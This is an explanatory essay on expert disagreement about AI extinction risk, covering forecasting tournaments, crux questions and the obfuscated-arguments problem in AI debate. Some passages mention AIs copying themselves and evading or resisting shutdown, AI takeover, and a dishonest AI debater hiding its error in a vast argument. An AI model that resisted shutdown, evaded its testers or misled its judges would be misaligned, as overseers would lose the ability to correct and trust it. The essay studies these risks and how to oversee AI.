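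### Experts who argued for two months

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts predicted disasters and had incentives to persuade one another. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Neither group persuaded the other much. Their forecasts for the near future were closer together. The superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, earlier than either group expected. The experts' forecast was less wrong, which counts a little in their favour, although predicting a mathematics competition differs greatly from predicting extinction.

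Some readers thought the superforecasters hadn't properly encountered the case for AI risk. To test this, the institute organized an "adversarial collaboration" in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The participants were 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI, mostly recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which also paid for the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31. They read background material, debated online and held about 35 moderated video calls, in which each person had to summarise the other's view.

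The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. A catastrophe counted as existential if it caused either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

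The discussions caused little of even this small change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had started to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. A fifth had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that people would survive, which isn't a catastrophe under this definition. There was no comparison group, so nobody knows how the estimates would have changed if the participants had never met.

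The disagreement doesn't seem to come from misunderstanding. At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked all participants for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists matched well. Both groups wrote, for example, that it is hard to kill literally everyone and that alignment is a hard technical problem. Each side could also describe the other's approach in the dispute over conjunctive and disjunctive arguments, but kept its own. One concerned participant explained that sceptics multiply the steps needed for extinction, while the concerned multiply the steps needed for survival.

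The two groups agreed about more than the table suggests. Both saw around a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group 40 percent, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives miserable within the next thousand years. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked in what year AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Like the podcast guests in *Why They Disagree*, the two groups differed mostly about what would happen and why, and seldom about values.

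The journal article *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) has a fair subtitle, but the participants didn't build or use an argument map. They talked, wrote and made forecasts, so the result is evidence of how hard it is to change these people's minds by argument, and only indirect evidence of what a map would do.

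### Which answers would narrow the gap?

The participants also looked for cruxes, in the form of questions that would be answered by 2030. They and the organizers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising. For each question, each participant estimated the chance that the answer would be yes and the chance of catastrophe if it was. The chance of catastrophe if the answer was no follows from those two numbers and the participant's overall estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

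To rank the questions, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the value of information, which is how much uncertainty an answer would remove on average. A standard measure of the uncertainty in a probability *p* is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Uncertainty here is measured by entropy, H, which is zero when someone is certain and highest at 50 percent. Suppose Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent. She thinks there is a 35 percent chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, she would raise her estimate to 28 percent, and if it doesn't, she would lower it to 15.7 percent. With natural logarithms, her uncertainty is now 0.500. Once she learns the answer, it will average 0.35 × H(0.28) + 0.65 × H(0.157), or 0.490, so the answer would remove about 2 percent of her uncertainty on average. That would have put the question among the concerned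 group's best.

The table shows the median answers to five of the questions. Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row may not be exactly consistent with each other.

| Question (by 2030) | Concerned: chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Sceptics: chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown? | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
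| Will three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk? | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Will the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction at 5% or more? | 30% | 28% | 16.7% | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Will major powers be at war for a year? | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.12% |
| Will AI solve novel mathematical problems? | 10% | 20% | 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% | 0.1% |

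The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic would learn nothing if alignment researchers changed theirs. This needn't be tribal, since when someone you trust changes their mind, it suggests there is good new evidence.

The last row shows that a question can sound impressive and still be a poor crux. Both groups thought a yes was unlikely, and AI has since proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. But both groups had said that a yes would hardly change their estimates of the risk.

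The first question, which mentioned METR (then called ARC Evals), an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, was the best for bringing the groups together. The pair whose disagreement it would reduce by the median amount were a sceptic, alias Blake, and a concerned participant, alias Yael. Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2 percent and Yael at 22.9 percent, a gap of 22.7 points.

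- Blake gave a 15 percent chance of a yes, which would move his estimate to 0.22 percent. A no would leave it at 0.196 percent.
- Yael gave a 31.5 percent chance of a yes, which would move her estimate to 30.5 percent. A no would lower it to 19.4 percent.

A yes would therefore widen the gap to 30.3 points, and a no would narrow it to 19.2. Combining their two forecasts gives a 22 percent chance of a yes, so the expected gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points. Rosenberg and colleagues, who use a logarithmic measure, put the reduction at only 5.35 percent of the gap, or 1.2 points, even though this was one of the best questions that 22 people could find in two months.

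The reason is that Blake and Yael disagree less about what the testers will find than about what it would mean. With an ideal crux, two people expect different answers but agree on what each answer would imply. If Blake had agreed that a yes implied a risk of 30 percent, he couldn't have given a yes a 15 percent chance and kept his overall estimate at 0.2 percent. On an argument map, Blake and Yael could accept the same premise and still dispute the arrow from it to the conclusion.

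People can disagree even about whether a piece of evidence suggests higher or lower risk. Of the 22 participants, 10 thought that world economic growth above 15 percent in some year before 2070 would be a sign of higher risk, because it would require very powerful AI. Eight thought it would be a sign of lower risk, because people would evidently have kept such AI under control. The other four thought it would make no difference.

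People may also be wrong about what would change their minds. Concerned participants were asked how high the risk would be if AIs killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events. Their median estimate was 37 percent when they spent ten minutes on the question but 17 percent when they spent about an hour, which was lower than their estimate without the events. Concerned participants also often said that new AI policies would have little effect on their estimates, yet three of them gave political attention to AI as their reason for lowering theirs. A map that identifies cruxes by asking people what their cruxes are may therefore mark the wrong ones.

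According to *all forecasting is conditional forecasting*, people often disagree because they break a problem down differently, and a list of conditional questions can miss this. It suggests borrowing someone else's breakdown and filling in your own probabilities. Carlsmith's reviewers did roughly this, and Soares's decision to merge some of the premises was probably as informative as his numbers.

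### Asking experts for a tree of questions

The Forecasting Research Institute had meanwhile been trying a more systematic way to find good questions. It interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and had them build "conditional trees", which are simplified Bayesian networks. An expert starts from the ultimate question, which Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) gives as whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. The expert then names an earlier event that has a reasonable chance of happening and would change their answer a lot. Next, they name a later event that would matter if the first one happened, and do the same for the case where it didn't. Each branch can therefore contain different questions, such as whether an AI treaty holds, which is worth asking only if governments have signed one.

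The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answers would affect their views, and the institute compared the results with those for the most active AI questions on two forecasting websites. Questions from the trees that would be answered by 2030 were, on average, nine times as informative as the popular questions, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in 40.

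This suggests that people who want to know whether AI will be catastrophic have been forecasting the wrong things, but it doesn't show that forecasting the better questions would give them an answer. Nobody had designed the popular questions to be informative about extinction, so they were easy to improve on, and a question nine times as informative can still provide little information. The eight judges were also all superforecasters, and in the adversarial collaboration, the questions that mattered to superforecasters were mostly different from the ones that mattered to people worried about AI.

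### "I can't find the flaw, but arguments like this are often wrong"

Many of the sceptics' objections did not target a particular premise. Blake said that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory", with an exception for theories that have a good basis in mathematics. Another sceptic distrusted all thought experiments after discussing many of them at college. Concerned participants who wanted a refutation of instrumental convergence could find this maddening, but it is coherent to think that each step of an argument is probably right and that the argument as a whole is probably wrong. If an argument has a hundred independent steps and you are 99 percent sure of each, the chance that they are all right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent.

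A list of premises has no place for the objection that long theoretical arguments are often wrong. An attack graph could include it as an argument that attacks the step from premises to conclusion. But if nothing attacked that argument, it would defeat the catastrophe case completely, when it should only lower confidence in the case. The objection would also apply to every long theoretical argument that AI will be safe.

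Probabilities work better here. Let *r* be the chance that the argument is reliable, *p* the risk if it is, and *q* the risk if it isn't. The overall risk is

r × p + (1 − r) × q

Suppose the argument implies a 40 percent risk, you think arguments of this kind are right one time in ten, and you would put the risk at 1 percent if you had never heard it. Your estimate should be 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 1, or 4.9 percent.

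The formula shows how little general distrust alone can lower an estimate. Even with *q* at zero, a person going from 40 percent to the sceptics' median of 0.12 percent would have to think that such arguments are right no more than three times in a thousand. Few people could defend a figure that low, and it is far lower than "often wrong" implies. The sceptics also had more specific reasons, such as the difficulty of killing everyone and the time it takes to put new technology to use. Those reasons can be put on a map, and a defender can ask how much they lower the estimate.

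In a Bayesian network, reliability could be a common parent of several premises. Suppose the theory predicts that AIs will resist being shut down, testers find that they do, and this result is five times as likely if the theory is reliable as if it isn't. Then *r* rises from 10 to 36 percent, and the overall risk from 4.9 to about 15 percent. Many of the sceptics seemed to reason this way. They weren't impressed by the theory, but the median sceptic would have raised their estimate of the risk tenfold if testers had found the dangerous abilities in the first row of the table.

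Another possibility is to average the detailed model with an outside view, as MTAIR did.

One objection is that people who disagreed about premise 3 will now just disagree about *r*, or about which past predictions are similar. In the collaboration, both sides accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claims were extraordinary. The sceptics thought it extraordinary that a species which had lasted hundreds of thousands of years would die out within decades. The concerned thought it extraordinary that people would survive alongside something more intelligent, since humans had wiped out so many large animals. Blake compared the fear of AI to the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000, but programmers had spent years fixing those computers, so the warnings may have been right and little went wrong because people acted on them.

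The complaint is mostly correct, but moving a dispute can be worthwhile. Two people who discover that they differ about *r* can stop arguing about gradient descent, at least for a while, and could instead collect old theoretical arguments about new technologies and count how many held up. They would probably disagree about which arguments to include, but that disagreement is smaller and more tractable than the original one.

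### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Sometimes a person has good reason to believe an argument is wrong but can't say where. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. They were working on a proposal for supervising very capable AIs, in which two AIs debate a question before a human judge. One AI supports its answer by breaking it into smaller claims. The other picks the claim it thinks is false, and the first must break that down too, until the dispute is about something simple enough for the judge to check. They hoped that an AI defending a false answer would always lose, because every false answer depends on a false claim and an honest opponent could keep pointing to it.

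This hope failed in experiments with people as the debaters. A dishonest debater could build an argument so large that the honest one knew it was wrong but couldn't find the mistake. For example, suppose a debater says that a number with hundreds of digits is prime, divides the possible factors into a million ranges, and makes a separate claim for each range that it contains no factor. A quick test can show the opponent that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors. The opponent then knows that at least one of the million claims is false but can't tell which. A claim picked at random will almost certainly be true, so checking it will make the dishonest debater look honest.

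The judge can't solve this by siding with anyone who says there must be a mistake somewhere, because people can say that about sound arguments too. A sceptic about AI risk may be like the honest opponent, with good general grounds for rejecting the conclusion but no faulty premise to point to, or may just be wrong. Someone who has only the map can't tell which. Breaking the premises into smaller ones makes each easier to check, but it also creates more places where a mistake could go unnoticed.

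In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate that avoids the problem under certain conditions. The opponent gives a probability for every claim instead of having to find the false one, and the first debater has to challenge one of those probabilities. The researchers proved that an honest debater can then win without needing far more computing power than a dishonest one. But the proof requires arguments to be stable, which roughly means that small errors in the probabilities of the steps can't change the conclusion much.

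The hundred-step argument is very sensitive to small changes in confidence. Lowering the probability of each step from 99 to 98 percent cuts the chance that every step is correct from 37 to 13 percent. With six steps, the same change lowers it only from 94 to 89 percent, so a short list like Carlsmith's looks much more robust. But each of Carlsmith's premises summarizes many pages of reasoning, and a sceptic could reply that his argument still contains the hundred steps without listing them.
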